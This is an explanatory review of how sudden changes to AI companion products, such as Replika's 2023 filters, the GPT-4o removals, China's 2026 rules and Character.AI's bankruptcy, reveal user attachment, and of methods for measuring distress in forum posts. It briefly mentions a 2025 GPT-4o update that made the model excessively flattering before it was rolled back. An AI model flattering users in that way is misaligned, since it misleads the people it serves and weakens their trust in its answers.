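# What abrupt changes to AI products reveal about user attachment, and how to measure it

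## What attachment to an AI is, and why a sudden change can reveal it

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI for that purpose, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. The company that runs a chatbot can change it or shut it down, and users rarely have a say. Some users have reacted to such changes much as people react to a breakup or a death. Researchers study these reactions as evidence of how strongly people bond with AI systems, because such evidence is hard to get any other way.

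One early and much-discussed case is Replika in February 2023. Replika is an app from the US company Luka in which each user talks to a personalised character, also called a Replika. It then had about 2 million users, 250,000 of them paying, as Tong reported for Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). For about $70 a year, a subscriber could make the character a romantic partner, and many subscribers used it for erotic role play, acting out sexual scenes by text. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, telling Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It said the app had no age check and gave minors wholly unsuitable replies. Luka blocked the app in Italy. At about the same time, users worldwide found that their Replikas no longer took part in erotic role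 play and answered with lines such as "let's change the subject". PC Gamer found no official communication or patch notes about the change.

The reason for the removal is disputed. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the removal as Luka's response to the Italian order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order and that she wanted to set safety standards.

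Users took it badly. Vice reported that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines, and one user there compared the change to losing a best friend. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had talked for three years to a character he named Lily Rose and considered his wife. He told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, because he did not know how to tell anyone that he was grieving. On 24 March Kuyda relented and let anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Butterworth did so at three in the morning. According to the Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Kuyda said the next day that only a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. It was too early to tell how many eventually would, but the figure is a reason not to assume that the forum represented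 all users.

In *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas, the Harvard Business School researcher who led the Replika study, says attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people security and support that make them more resilient. He also sees a risk that users become vulnerable to what the company does. A Norwegian woman in her fifties described both the benefit and the vulnerability in a Longreads article. Her Replika, Max, had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and then Luka's filters applied to Max as they did to every other Replika.

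### What a companion's personality consists of

Several layers of software produce a companion's personality, and the company can change any of them separately. Users talk about the personality as if it were one thing.

An AI companion runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting the next word. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) describes how developers turn such a model into a Replika companion. They train it on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of dialogue, then adjust it using people's ratings of its replies. Replacing the model or training it further can change the humour, warmth and phrasing of every companion that runs on it.

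The character instructions are layered on top of the model and specify a name, a relationship, some traits, and sometimes a manner of speaking. Replika users choose these from menus, while users of general assistants often write their own. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 28% of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them.

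Memory is stored separately from the model. According to the Italian regulator's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, Luka said that its database could hold a user's basic profile, conversation topics and stated preferences, while the model generated each reply from the latest messages in the chat. If the company deletes the stored data, or feeds less of it to the model, the model's replies no longer draw on the shared history.

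The safety filters and scripts come last. When a user types something affectionate, the software gathers the character description, whatever it has stored about the user and the recent messages, and the model drafts a reply. A filter then checks the user's message, the draft or both, and can replace the draft with a stock sentence if it finds a forbidden subject. The February 2023 change seems to have been made mostly at this last step. In a statement of 12 February, which the blogger giovanh reproduces in a fierce attack on the company, Kuyda said the filters were "here to stay". The model may well have kept drafting the same replies as before.

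Users experienced it differently. Some told Vice that their Replikas seemed not to remember them. giovanh quotes a user who had to check every comment for words that might trigger a script, and who felt that Luka had changed the companion's entire personality. When Luka later moved people to a newer and more capable model, another user reported a reply that said the two of them were not a couple. The filter and the model upgrade were quite different technical changes, but they led to much the same complaint.

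These users are describing identity discontinuity, the perception that an AI is no longer the same one after a change. De Freitas and colleagues take the idea from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person, for instance after a neurodegenerative disease. In that research, changes in moral character or personality affect the judgment more than lost memories do. If people judge AI companions the same way, an update that makes a companion colder should hurt users more than one that erases its stored facts, and even a technical improvement could feel like a loss.

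### Attachment, dependence, habit and practical reliance

Attachment is a bond in which the user seeks closeness to one particular AI, draws security from it and feels distress at separation. A Replika user in giovanh's collection wrote that the money did not matter and that he wanted "my dear friend of over 3 years back the way she was". A different chatbot, however good, would not have met that request. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises attachment theory as holding that people form such bonds when they perceive a partner as safe and reliable. A chatbot that answers at any hour and does not judge fits that description rather well.

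Emotional dependence is relying on an AI to manage one's feelings so heavily that using it, or being without it, impairs daily life. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, quotes a Character.AI user for whom the app had become "the only social interaction I get on a daily basis". This is at least close to dependence, though we can't tell from a single post whether the app was displacing other company or filling an existing gap. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), reliance becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the user's autonomy, rather than at a particular amount of use.

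Attachment to an AI is different from dependence on it, and a person can have one without the other. A man may love his AI companion and miss it on holiday, yet still sleep, work and see his friends. Someone else may be unable to get through an evening without a chatbot to calm her down, but not care much which one she uses.

A habit is use that a time or place triggers with little thought, such as opening the app in bed every night. If the app disappears, the person will probably keep reaching for it for a week or two, then settle on something else. Practical reliance is the use of an AI to get things done. A translator who has built her working day around one model loses time and money when the company retires it, and she may be furious. But an equally good tool makes up for the loss.

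### How common emotional use is

The most quoted figure for Britain comes from *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body. Of 2,028 UK participants, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) collected these answers at the start of a month-long trial, which they describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Their sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to spend weeks talking to an AI, which may push the numbers up a little.

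Newer American polls seem at first to conflict. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and fewer used them for companionship. Three months later, a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users".

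Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions. Rainie and Husser, who ran the Elon poll, counted a wide range of social uses, and 66% of their companion users had used AI for entertainment. Only 32% had discussed feelings with it, 20% had turned to it out of loneliness and 9% had used it for romantic chat. As shares of all internet-using adults, these are roughly 9%, 5% and 2%. The 9% who had discussed feelings is close to Pew's one in ten. In Britain, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reported in July that people who use AI tools increasingly turn to them for personal support and companionship.

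Little AI companionship happens on apps built for it. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 54% used ChatGPT most and 1% used Character.AI most. A change to a general assistant, such as OpenAI's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, can therefore affect far more emotionally involved users than the closure of a specialised app.

These polls measure use rather than attachment. The closest they come to measuring attachment is asking people how they would feel about losing AI. In the Elon poll, 38% of companion users agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. When asked about losing the chance to discuss personal matters with it, 24% said they would miss that a lot and 36% said not at all. Yet 45% of the same group described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or a calculator. People may be poor at predicting how they would react to such a loss, and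 their answers clearly depend on how the question is worded.

### Why separation brings attachment out

While the AI keeps working, attachment, habit and practical reliance can look alike. Any of them could lead someone to chat for an hour every evening. Enjoyment ratings alone can also mislead, because they can fall while signs of attachment grow. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who talked to a version tuned to seek a relationship found it slightly less engaging with each session, but their sadness when conversations ended grew over the four weeks. Most of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The rise was small, about two points a week on average across all versions of the AI, but this was after only a month of short conversations.

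Attachment theory gives a reason to expect a sudden change to reveal attachment. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory largely from watching how young children reacted to losing contact with their caregivers. While a child's mother is in the room, the child plays, and an observer sees little of the bond. When she leaves, the child protests and looks for her, then grieves if she stays away. Applied to an AI companion, the theory predicts that attached users would protest a change by demanding that the company bring the old version back. They would search for the former character by trying prompt after prompt or returning to old versions. They would also grieve, feeling a sadness and longing that a substitute does not relieve.

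All of these appeared in the Replika case. Users wrote open letters to Kuyda, Butterworth watched for glimpses of the old Lily Rose between cold replies, and people wrote that they were crying. Protest is the weakest evidence of attachment among them, since a customer who paid for a year of a feature and lost it a month later would have good reason to complain even without being attached.

A sudden change also helps to separate cause from effect. If heavy users of AI companions are more depressed than other people, the companions may have made them depressed, depressed people may seek out companions, or something else, such as a bereavement, may cause both. De Freitas and colleagues raise this objection to much of the earlier research. The cleanest test would be to take companions away from a randomly chosen half of a group of devoted users, but few ethics boards would allow that.

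The next best option is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's and users' control that changes conditions for some people, or at a known time, so that researchers can estimate its effects. Luka's filters are an example. The company didn't install them because users were in a low mood in early February, so if distress jumped just afterwards, low mood driving people to the app would be a poor explanation. De Freitas and colleagues studied the event this way and found more mourning and more signs of poor mental health in forum posts after it.

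Researchers who use this method can't control the event they study, and this one was messy. According to giovanh, Replika began filtering some conversations in January, but Kuyda did not confirm until 12 February that the filters would stay. Between those dates, Vice tested erotic role play and got different results on consecutive days. The Italian order was in the news at the same time and may itself have alarmed users. The loss also varied by country, since users in Italy lost the app altogether, while users elsewhere kept a companion that no longer answered as it used to. At least one of the users who kept the app wrote that it would have hurt less if Luka had simply closed down.

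## Choosing an event and recording what changed

Nobody knows which day Replika's filters began, which weakens any comparison of users before and after them. Researchers call it a disruption when a company alters or ends a relationship users already have with an AI. Which disruptions they choose to study determines much of what they can conclude.

### What makes an event informative

The best events to study are ones users didn't expect. If users know of a closure weeks ahead, they can say goodbye, copy their chats or move to another app, so part of their reaction comes before the closure itself. In April 2026 the Chinese government published rules on humanlike chatbots, to take effect in July. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a woman named Tang, who developed stories with characters on the ByteDance app Doubao, recalled that news of the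 rules had made her "very worried and scared" in May. She assumed Doubao would keep its characters, and the official notice in early July still shocked her. A researcher who used May and June as the baseline would underestimate how much the notice raised users' worry, because some were already worried in those months.

One drawback of a surprise change is that people may be angry about the lack of warning as well as sad about the companion, and a count of upset posts combines the two.

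The timing should also be unrelated to how users are feeling. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Disrupted Companionship* that the company behind Moxie, a talking robot for children, closed because a funding round collapsed, which had nothing to do with the children's mood that month. Safety changes are harder to use because companies often make them in response to harm. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed, and news of such a death can distress people regardless of what the company does. The time of year can also affect how users feel. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, the day before Valentine's Day, and Replika's filters also spread in early February. Posts about loneliness may well rise in that week every year, and a trend drawn from the previous three months would not predict the rise.

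Many events have no clear first day. Users of the chatbot app Chai discovered some new limits only when they ran into them, and the explanation came later in Reddit comments. When a change reaches people over several weeks, the reaction grows slowly and looks like ordinary drift. Even a public announcement can be recorded under the wrong date. Character.AI's bankruptcy notice is dated 12 October 2026, but the company posted it shortly before 04:00 on 13 October in Coordinated Universal Time, which many datasets use. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that Doubao told users about its closure on the night of Friday 3 July, while Caixin's *千问、豆包将下线“智能体”功能 AI陪聊产品政策收紧* (2026) dates the notice to 4 July. In a daily count of posts, a one-day error can put the first wave of reaction in the "before" period.

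Researchers also need a comparison group of users who were not subject to the change during the same weeks. Character.AI's ban provides one because adults kept the access that teenagers lost, and 17-year-old users differ little from 18-year-olds. But adults read the same forums as teenagers and may have feared losing access next. Some teenagers had presumably registered as adults, and forum posts seldom give the writer's age.

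When a company reverses a change, the reversal helps to rule out coincidence. If distress jumps when a companion disappears and drops when it returns, any other explanation has to account for the timing of both. The drop is harder to interpret than the jump, because distress fades anyway and the people hurt most may have left the forum by then. Companies also seldom restore exactly the same companion.

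### A catalogue of 30 disruptions

Most research on disruptions has looked at one event at a time. Do and colleagues instead compiled 30 events on 19 platforms, from February 2023 to May 2026. They aimed for variety and do not present the list as complete.

They first searched Google Play for "AI" and "AI companion" and found 152 apps that people could use for companionship. They kept the 79 with at least a million downloads. For each one, they searched Google and Google News for the app's name together with words such as "update", "ban", "retire" and "remove". Because closed apps disappear from the store, they also searched for phrases such as "AI relationship" paired with "shut down". Sixteen of the 19 platforms specialise in companionship or support, including three mental-health chatbots and one robot. The other three are the general assistants ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi. Google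 Play does not operate in mainland China, so the method would probably miss most Chinese apps.

An event counted only if the platform started it, it affected people who already had a relationship with the AI, and an official statement or news report confirmed what happened and when. There also had to be a documented negative reaction, unless users lost the service or the companion altogether.

Do and colleagues added the last condition to exclude routine updates that made no difference to anyone, but it selects events by the outcome they want to study. Suppose companies changed the models behind their companions 200 times in those three years, and ten of the changes caused an outcry. The catalogue would contain only those ten, and the average reaction to "a model change" would be the average reaction to those ten. So when Do and colleagues find that distress in forum posts rose after a typical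 event, the finding covers closures and changes that users had already been seen to dislike, and doesn't show the likely effect of the next update.

The same condition probably has the opposite effect on comparisons within the catalogue. Mild changes were included only if they had upset people, so the gap between mild and severe changes should look smaller than it is. Closures are largely unaffected, though the catalogue would still miss a small app that closed without any press coverage. Do and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too many controversial events and recommend that future catalogues choose events without looking at users' reactions. One way to do this would be to log every change in companies' release notes, including those nobody complained about.

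### Types of change and the reasons for them

Do and colleagues sorted the events by what changed for the user, giving each event one type.

| Type | Events | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or termination | 11 | A service, character or model disappears | Closure of the companion app Soulmate |
| Less interaction or shorter history | 7 | Users can chat less, or keep less of what they wrote | Chai showing only the last 14 days of chat |
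| Narrower interaction | 5 | Some subjects or kinds of role play are off limits | Character.AI's limits on romance for teenagers |
| Change of model | 4 | The character stays but runs on a different or updated model | Character.AI's move to its PipSqueak 2 model |
| Loss of one way in | 2 | The companion is available only by another route | SpicyChat's iPhone app |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | One distinct function ends | Replika's erotic role play |

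Do and colleagues first based these categories mainly on whether a service was still running. That did not work when a platform kept running but removed one character or model, because users described these removals in much the same terms as a full closure. The researchers therefore classed both as withdrawals. Of the 11 withdrawals, eight ended a whole service and three removed a character or model.

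Some events fit more than one category. Replika is the only case of feature removal, but its filter on erotic messages also narrowed what users could talk about, so the event could have gone in that category instead. For users in Italy, who lost the app, it was closer to a withdrawal. A researcher who needs to know what people lost should record it separately for each group of users.

Do and colleagues attribute 15 events to safety or legal compliance, 11 to commercial or organisational circumstances and five to product development, with one event counted twice. The commercial cases look like better natural experiments, because a company that runs out of money isn't responding to its users' state of mind. But a failing app may already have lost its casual users and kept the devoted ones.

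The compliance group includes both changes that companies made out of concern for users and Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims. The removal may be one of the most useful events in the catalogue, because a rights holder's complaint has nothing to do with how users feel, people attached to the removed characters lost them completely, and people attached to other characters on the same site kept theirs. To use it, a researcher would need a list of the deleted characters with dates, and a way to tell which users had talked to them.

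### Four dimensions of risk

Because two events of the same type can feel very different to users, Do and colleagues also rated every event high or low on four dimensions. They used only facts that an observer could establish by the time the change took effect, so a company could rate a change it is still planning in the same way. Two researchers rated all the events independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

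An event rates high on relational discontinuity if it removes or substantially restricts something that users relied on to keep the relationship going. Twenty-two events rated high, including every withdrawal and all five cases of narrower interaction. The two GPT-4o events illustrate the boundary between high and low. The model's removal in August 2025 rates high. The update that April, which made the model excessively flattering and which OpenAI soon rolled back, rates low because users had the same model and functions throughout.

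This rule leaves out changes of personality, which are an important part of De Freitas and colleagues' account of identity discontinuity. Users complained that PipSqueak 2 made characters repetitive and inconsistent with their earlier personalities, but the update rates low on this dimension because no function disappeared. Identity discontinuity would need a separate measure.

Population vulnerability is high if the change directly affects people at greater risk because of their age, health or stage of development, as it did in nine events. Moxie, for instance, was for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Many users of ordinary companion apps are lonely or distressed too, but Do and colleagues did not infer vulnerability from how upset people were after the change, because that would use the reaction to explain itself.

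The other two dimensions concern how the company handled the change. Communication deficit is high if the company did not give users adequate information beforehand about the nature, scope and timing of the change, as it was in 20 events. Soulmate rates low because it gave about a week's notice. Transition-support deficit is high if the company offered nothing concrete to help users through the change, as it was in 22 events. Concrete help includes a conversation export, temporary access to the old model, a refund, a farewell conversation or mental-health resources, but not an apology. Soulmate offered none of these, whereas Inflection let users of Pi export their conversations.

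The high-or-low ratings are crude. A week's notice and three months' notice get the same rating, and so do a refund and a working copy of the old companion. A record of a new event would be more useful if it included the date of each announcement, the hour and time zone at which the change took effect, who lost what, and anything that was later restored.

### The main events

These are the main events other than Replika's. Do and colleagues describe the first two without giving dates. Soulmate closed in 2023, and Moxie's maker announced in late 2024 that it was closing.

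| Event | Date | What users lost | Notice | Who was affected | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate closes | 2023 | The whole service | About a week | All users | No |
| Moxie's maker closes | Late 2024 | The cloud service behind the robot | Some, in advance | Children aged five to ten and their families | Partly: OpenMoxie software was meant to keep basic functions |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | One model in ChatGPT | None | ChatGPT users, for whom it was the default | Yes |
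| Character.AI's ban on under-18s | Late November 2025 | Open-ended chat, after a two-hour daily limit | About a month | Users under 18 | No |
| GPT-4o, retirement | 13 February 2026 | The same model | About two weeks | Users who still chose it | No |
| Qwen removes characters | 10 July 2026 | Characters, settings and past chats | Six days | Users with characters, number unknown | No |
| Doubao removes characters | 15 July 2026 | Characters at once, records on 15 October | Twelve days | Users with characters, number unknown | No |
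| Character.AI files for bankruptcy | 12 October 2026 | Nothing yet: closure if no buyer came forward | The filing was itself a warning | All users | A buyer won the auction; court approval pending |

### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. OpenAI restored it after users objected, and later acknowledged that some people had needed more time and preferred its conversational style. OpenAI removed it again, permanently, on 13 February 2026.

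The August and February removals involved the same company and model, but comparing them wouldn't by itself show whether warning helps. The clearest difference on Do and colleagues' dimensions is in communication, where August would rate high for lack of notice and February low. But if users took the second removal more or less calmly, the notice would be only one of several possible reasons.

One is that the two changes affected different people. The August change affected everyone who used the default model, GPT-4o, including many who could not have named it. By February GPT-5 had long been the default, and the people still using GPT-4o had chosen it. They were surely fewer and probably more attached, so total distress could have fallen between the two dates while distress per person rose.

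These users had also lost the model once before and had seen protest work. They had six months to prepare, so "two weeks' notice" understates the warning they had. By February there was an organised movement, Keep4o, with a hashtag and practised arguments.

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to other models, whichever model the user had picked. Wu reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this publicly late that month. Those conversations mattered most to people who used GPT-4o as a companion, so part of their loss came months before the model was retired. A study that treated the autumn as a normal period would therefore have the wrong baseline.

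The two removals are more useful studied separately than compared to measure the effect of notice. The August removal began abruptly and was later reversed, and its timing was set by a product launch. But GPT-5 arrived the same day, so anger at the new model appeared together with sadness about the old one. By February the newer model was six months old, so shock at its arrival can't explain much of the reaction. The people who protested then could easily have switched at any time in those six months and hadn't. We would expect this of users who were attached to GPT-4o, but people whose work depended on its style might have done the same.

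The February retirement of GPT-4o also has several dates to record. OpenAI announced it about two weeks in advance. On 17 February, the company removed the corresponding version from its API, the service through which programmers use its models, so anyone still using GPT-4o that way lost it four days after everyone else.

### China's rules and the removals of July 2026

On 10 April 2026 five Chinese government agencies published rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers may not induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must carry out a safety assessment before launching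 a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These rules still allow adults to have AI companions, and specialised apps continue to offer them, but several large companies removed the feature from their general assistants. Tencent took user-made characters out of its Yuanbao app on 30 June, and NetEase Cloud Music closed its Miaoshi app on 14 July, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao made similar changes in the same fortnight.

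ByteDance mentioned only "product function adjustments" in its notice. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026) in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* thought the companies also wanted to spend less on features that earned little. That is plausible, but commercial motives alone are unlikely to have led four companies to act within 15 days of one another. The rules almost certainly set the timing, even if they did not compel the removals. The timing is what matters for a natural experiment, and no company chose mid-July because of how users felt that week.

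The number of people affected is unknown. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but neither company has said how many of them kept a companion. ByteDance last counted the characters on Doubao in 2024, when there were more than 8 million and the app had 26 million monthly users.

### Qwen and Doubao compared

Sixth Tone writes that both apps ended their companion features on 15 July, Qwen immediately and Doubao with a grace period. But according to the notices that Chen quotes, Qwen switched off its humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its remaining ones on 15 July. Users then lost access to settings and past conversations. Doubao's characters stopped on 15 July, but users could read and export their conversations until 15 October. A study that dated both shutdowns to 15 July would include the first five days of Qwen's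 shutdown in the period before the event.

Both companies gave notice and ended the conversations. The two removals would differ on only one of Do and colleagues' dimensions, transition support, which Doubao offered and Qwen apparently did not. If Qwen users became more distressed than similar Doubao users, that would be some evidence that keeping the records helps.

Comparing the two apps would give weak evidence, because users chose their own app and may have differed in age, attachment and what they used characters for. Doubao users also had six more days to prepare, and ByteDance offered them a replacement along with the archive by directing them to Maoxiang, its specialised companion app. Sixth Tone says users could migrate their characters there, whereas The Next Web says they had to rebuild them from scratch. Several users were disappointed with the result. Tang gave up on Maoxiang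 because of the advertisements and because the AI slipped out of character so easily.

It is also unclear whether an archive reduces distress. Li, a postgraduate in Kunming, told Sixth Tone that after losing her Doubao character Scaramouche, she kept scrolling through their old chats and used text-to-speech software to save his voice. This may have comforted her or prolonged her distress. A survey taken two weeks after the shutdown could not distinguish short, intense grief from longer, milder grief.

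Doubao's timetable may be more informative than the comparison with Qwen, because its users lost two things at different times that are usually lost together. They could no longer interact with their characters after July, and they lost the records in October. Qwen's users, who had already lost their records in July, could be the comparison group for October. If distress rose again among Doubao users around 15 October but not among Qwen users, the records themselves must have mattered. If it did not rise among Doubao users, it could simply be because those who cared had already exported everything.

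Official notice is also a poor guide to what users experienced. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. The Kunming student spent the last day with Scaramouche going over shared memories. Researchers should check when the company announced a closure and also ask users when they learned of it.

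The Next Web says the rules give users no right to take their data with them, but Latham & Watkins' summary says providers must let users copy and delete their chat history. Qwen closed its humanlike characters five days before that duty began.

### Character.AI and the threat of a loss

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), Character.AI announced that it had filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company in financial trouble keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company hoped to find a buyer and said it would otherwise wind the platform down. The service kept running, subscriptions stayed active, and users could still export their data.

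This makes the filing a threat of loss, which is rare among the events researchers have studied. When a company removes or alters a companion, an upset user may be complaining about a worse product. On 13 October 2026, Character.AI's product was the same as two days earlier, so distress at that point could only come from what people expected or from the news itself. Attachment theory predicts that the prospect of separation is enough to cause distress.

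However, users had other reasons to be alarmed by the news. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. A user who panicked in November might have feared losing a companion, or that a stranger would buy two years of intimate messages. Researchers would have to read what people wrote to tell these fears apart.

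The threat also came in stages. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the court approved the bidding procedures on 4 November and set the auction for 1 December. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and planned to keep it running. Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts belonging to under-18s, who had lost open-ended chat a year earlier, would not transfer.

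The sale still needs the court's approval. The hearing was moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, so there was no ruling as of 5 December. If the judge approves, the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Adults will then have faced the prospect of a loss that did not happen, and researchers can check whether their distress fell after 2 December or only once the sale was certain. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder is entitled to the platform, and closure becomes likely only if that sale fails too.

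## Measuring distress in forum posts

Most studies of disruptions start with public forums, usually on Reddit, because researchers can't plan a survey ahead of a change they don't expect. People were already writing about their Replikas in January 2023, for example, and those posts are still available. The posts are dated and were written at the time, so researchers don't have to rely on users remembering months later how they felt. It is hard, however, to turn thousands of messages into a number that measures distress rather than sarcasm or demands for a refund.

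### Collecting posts and fixing the window

The choice of forum can affect how much distress a study detects. To study the Replika filters, De Freitas and colleagues used posts from every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name, where most people presumably had a Replika. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied reactions to new models from several companies, including GPT-5. In their dataset, about 86% of posts on OpenAI's models came from r/ChatGPT, a general forum that also attracts programmers and students. A few hundred grieving users could be very upset there without changing the overall figures much.

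Researchers also have to decide whether to include comments. De Freitas and colleagues counted only posts that started a thread, while Do and colleagues also counted comments. Comments made up 6.4 million of the 7.1 million items they collected for the 19 events with a clear start date and enough activity. Including comments brings in many more people, but software may well count a sympathetic reply, such as "I'm so sorry for your loss", as sad.

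The window is the period around the change that the posts come from. De Freitas and colleagues used posts from January and February 2023 and split them at 3 February, giving 33 days before and 26 after. Do and colleagues used 90 days before and 14 after. A longer period before the change gives a steadier baseline. A short period after it captures the initial reaction but can't show how long that reaction lasts.

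Rahimzadeh and colleagues used windows of 46 days before and after OpenAI's releases. The window after GPT-5 therefore ran until late September 2025, well after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, so the average mixes people who had lost the model with people who had it back. They acknowledge that long windows can smooth out short reactions. For Replika, if some filtering began in January, some of the "before" posts were already complaints about it, and the measured rise is too small.

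Researchers should choose the window before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick the one that shows the biggest jump. They can also repeat the analysis with other windows. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did this for the topics people discussed and found broadly similar changes with windows as short as 60% of the original length.

### Five ways to code a post

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive, negative or neutral. De Freitas and colleagues used one from *XLM-T* (Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2021), built on a language model trained on millions of tweets. Replika posts averaged 57 words and some were far longer, so one post could easily contain both gratitude and despair. A single label also doesn't show what the feeling is about. Someone who writes "I love her and I can't stop crying" is positive about the companion and probably furious with the company.

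Emotion classifiers are more specific. The one that De Freitas and colleagues used labels each text as one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise) or "neutral", and its developer trained it on six datasets, according to the model's description, Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*. PromptLayer's *emotion english distilroberta base* puts its accuracy at 66% in the developer's own test, against 14% for guessing. The classifier may do worse on a forum full of in-jokes about chatbots.

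Researchers can measure distress by counting the posts that contain words or phrases from a list. The mental-health list in the Replika study included "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Anyone can check why a post was counted, but this method misses people who express distress in other words.

Do and colleagues used a more elaborate list that other researchers built from over 50,000 posts in grief forums. It scores the language of grief for pleasantness and emotional intensity. The language was, if anything, more pleasant after changes that cut off more of the relationship. People who miss a companion may write about love and happy memories, so a pleasant score doesn't rule out grief.

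Do and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal expression with classifiers trained on forums about those problems, such as r/SuicideWatch. These programs learn which short runs of words are typical of each forum. They were about 90% accurate on posts held back from training, but a classifier that accurate can still measure a rare problem poorly. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 are truly suicidal and the classifier is right about 90% of posts of either kind. It flags 9 of the 10 suicidal posts and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, for a total of 108. If the number of suicidal posts doubles to 20, it flags 116, an increase of only 7%.

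The measurement could also overstate distress. When a companion app closes, its forum fills with words like "gone", "goodbye" and "the end", which are probably also common on r/SuicideWatch. Part of a measured rise could therefore come from the subject of the posts rather than the writers' mood.

In hand coding, people read the posts and label them using written rules. Two or more people usually code the same posts, and researchers report how well the coders agree, often as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reading is slow, so in most studies researchers hand-code a small sample and use it to check a faster method.

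The newest of those faster methods is to give a large language model the rules and have it code every post. It can follow much subtler rules than a tweet classifier can. Rahimzadeh and colleagues told theirs to judge each poster's stance towards the AI system, use only explicit evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. But these rules measure opinions of a product, and someone can write a very negative post about GPT-5 without being distressed.

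### Checking the labels against human readers

Researchers who check a method against human readers usually report its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the readers agree belong in the category. Recall is the share of posts in the category that the method flagged.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues had three people label 150 posts, then compared the majority label for each post with the language model's. The three readers agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.71. The model labelled 51 posts negative, compared with 42 for the majority of readers. It identified 95% of the posts the majority judged negative, but the majority disagreed with 22% of its negative labels and about a third of its positive ones.

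An overcount like this does little damage to a before-and-after comparison if it is the same in both periods, but it can distort the comparison if it changes. Suppose a classifier flags 100 posts as sad before an update and 400 after, and readers confirm 80% of the first group but only 50% of the second, because people have started joking about the update. Sad posts have then risen from 80 to 200, a factor of 2.5 rather than 4. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that errors related to what is being studied can distort a result, however small they are on average.

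The sample for hand coding should therefore include posts from both periods, including some that the classifier did not flag, and the coders should not see the dates. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) also recommends checking the errors in each category separately instead of relying on average accuracy. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did report each category, but they balanced their sample across the three labels, so it doesn't show whether the classifier made more mistakes after GPT-5 than before.

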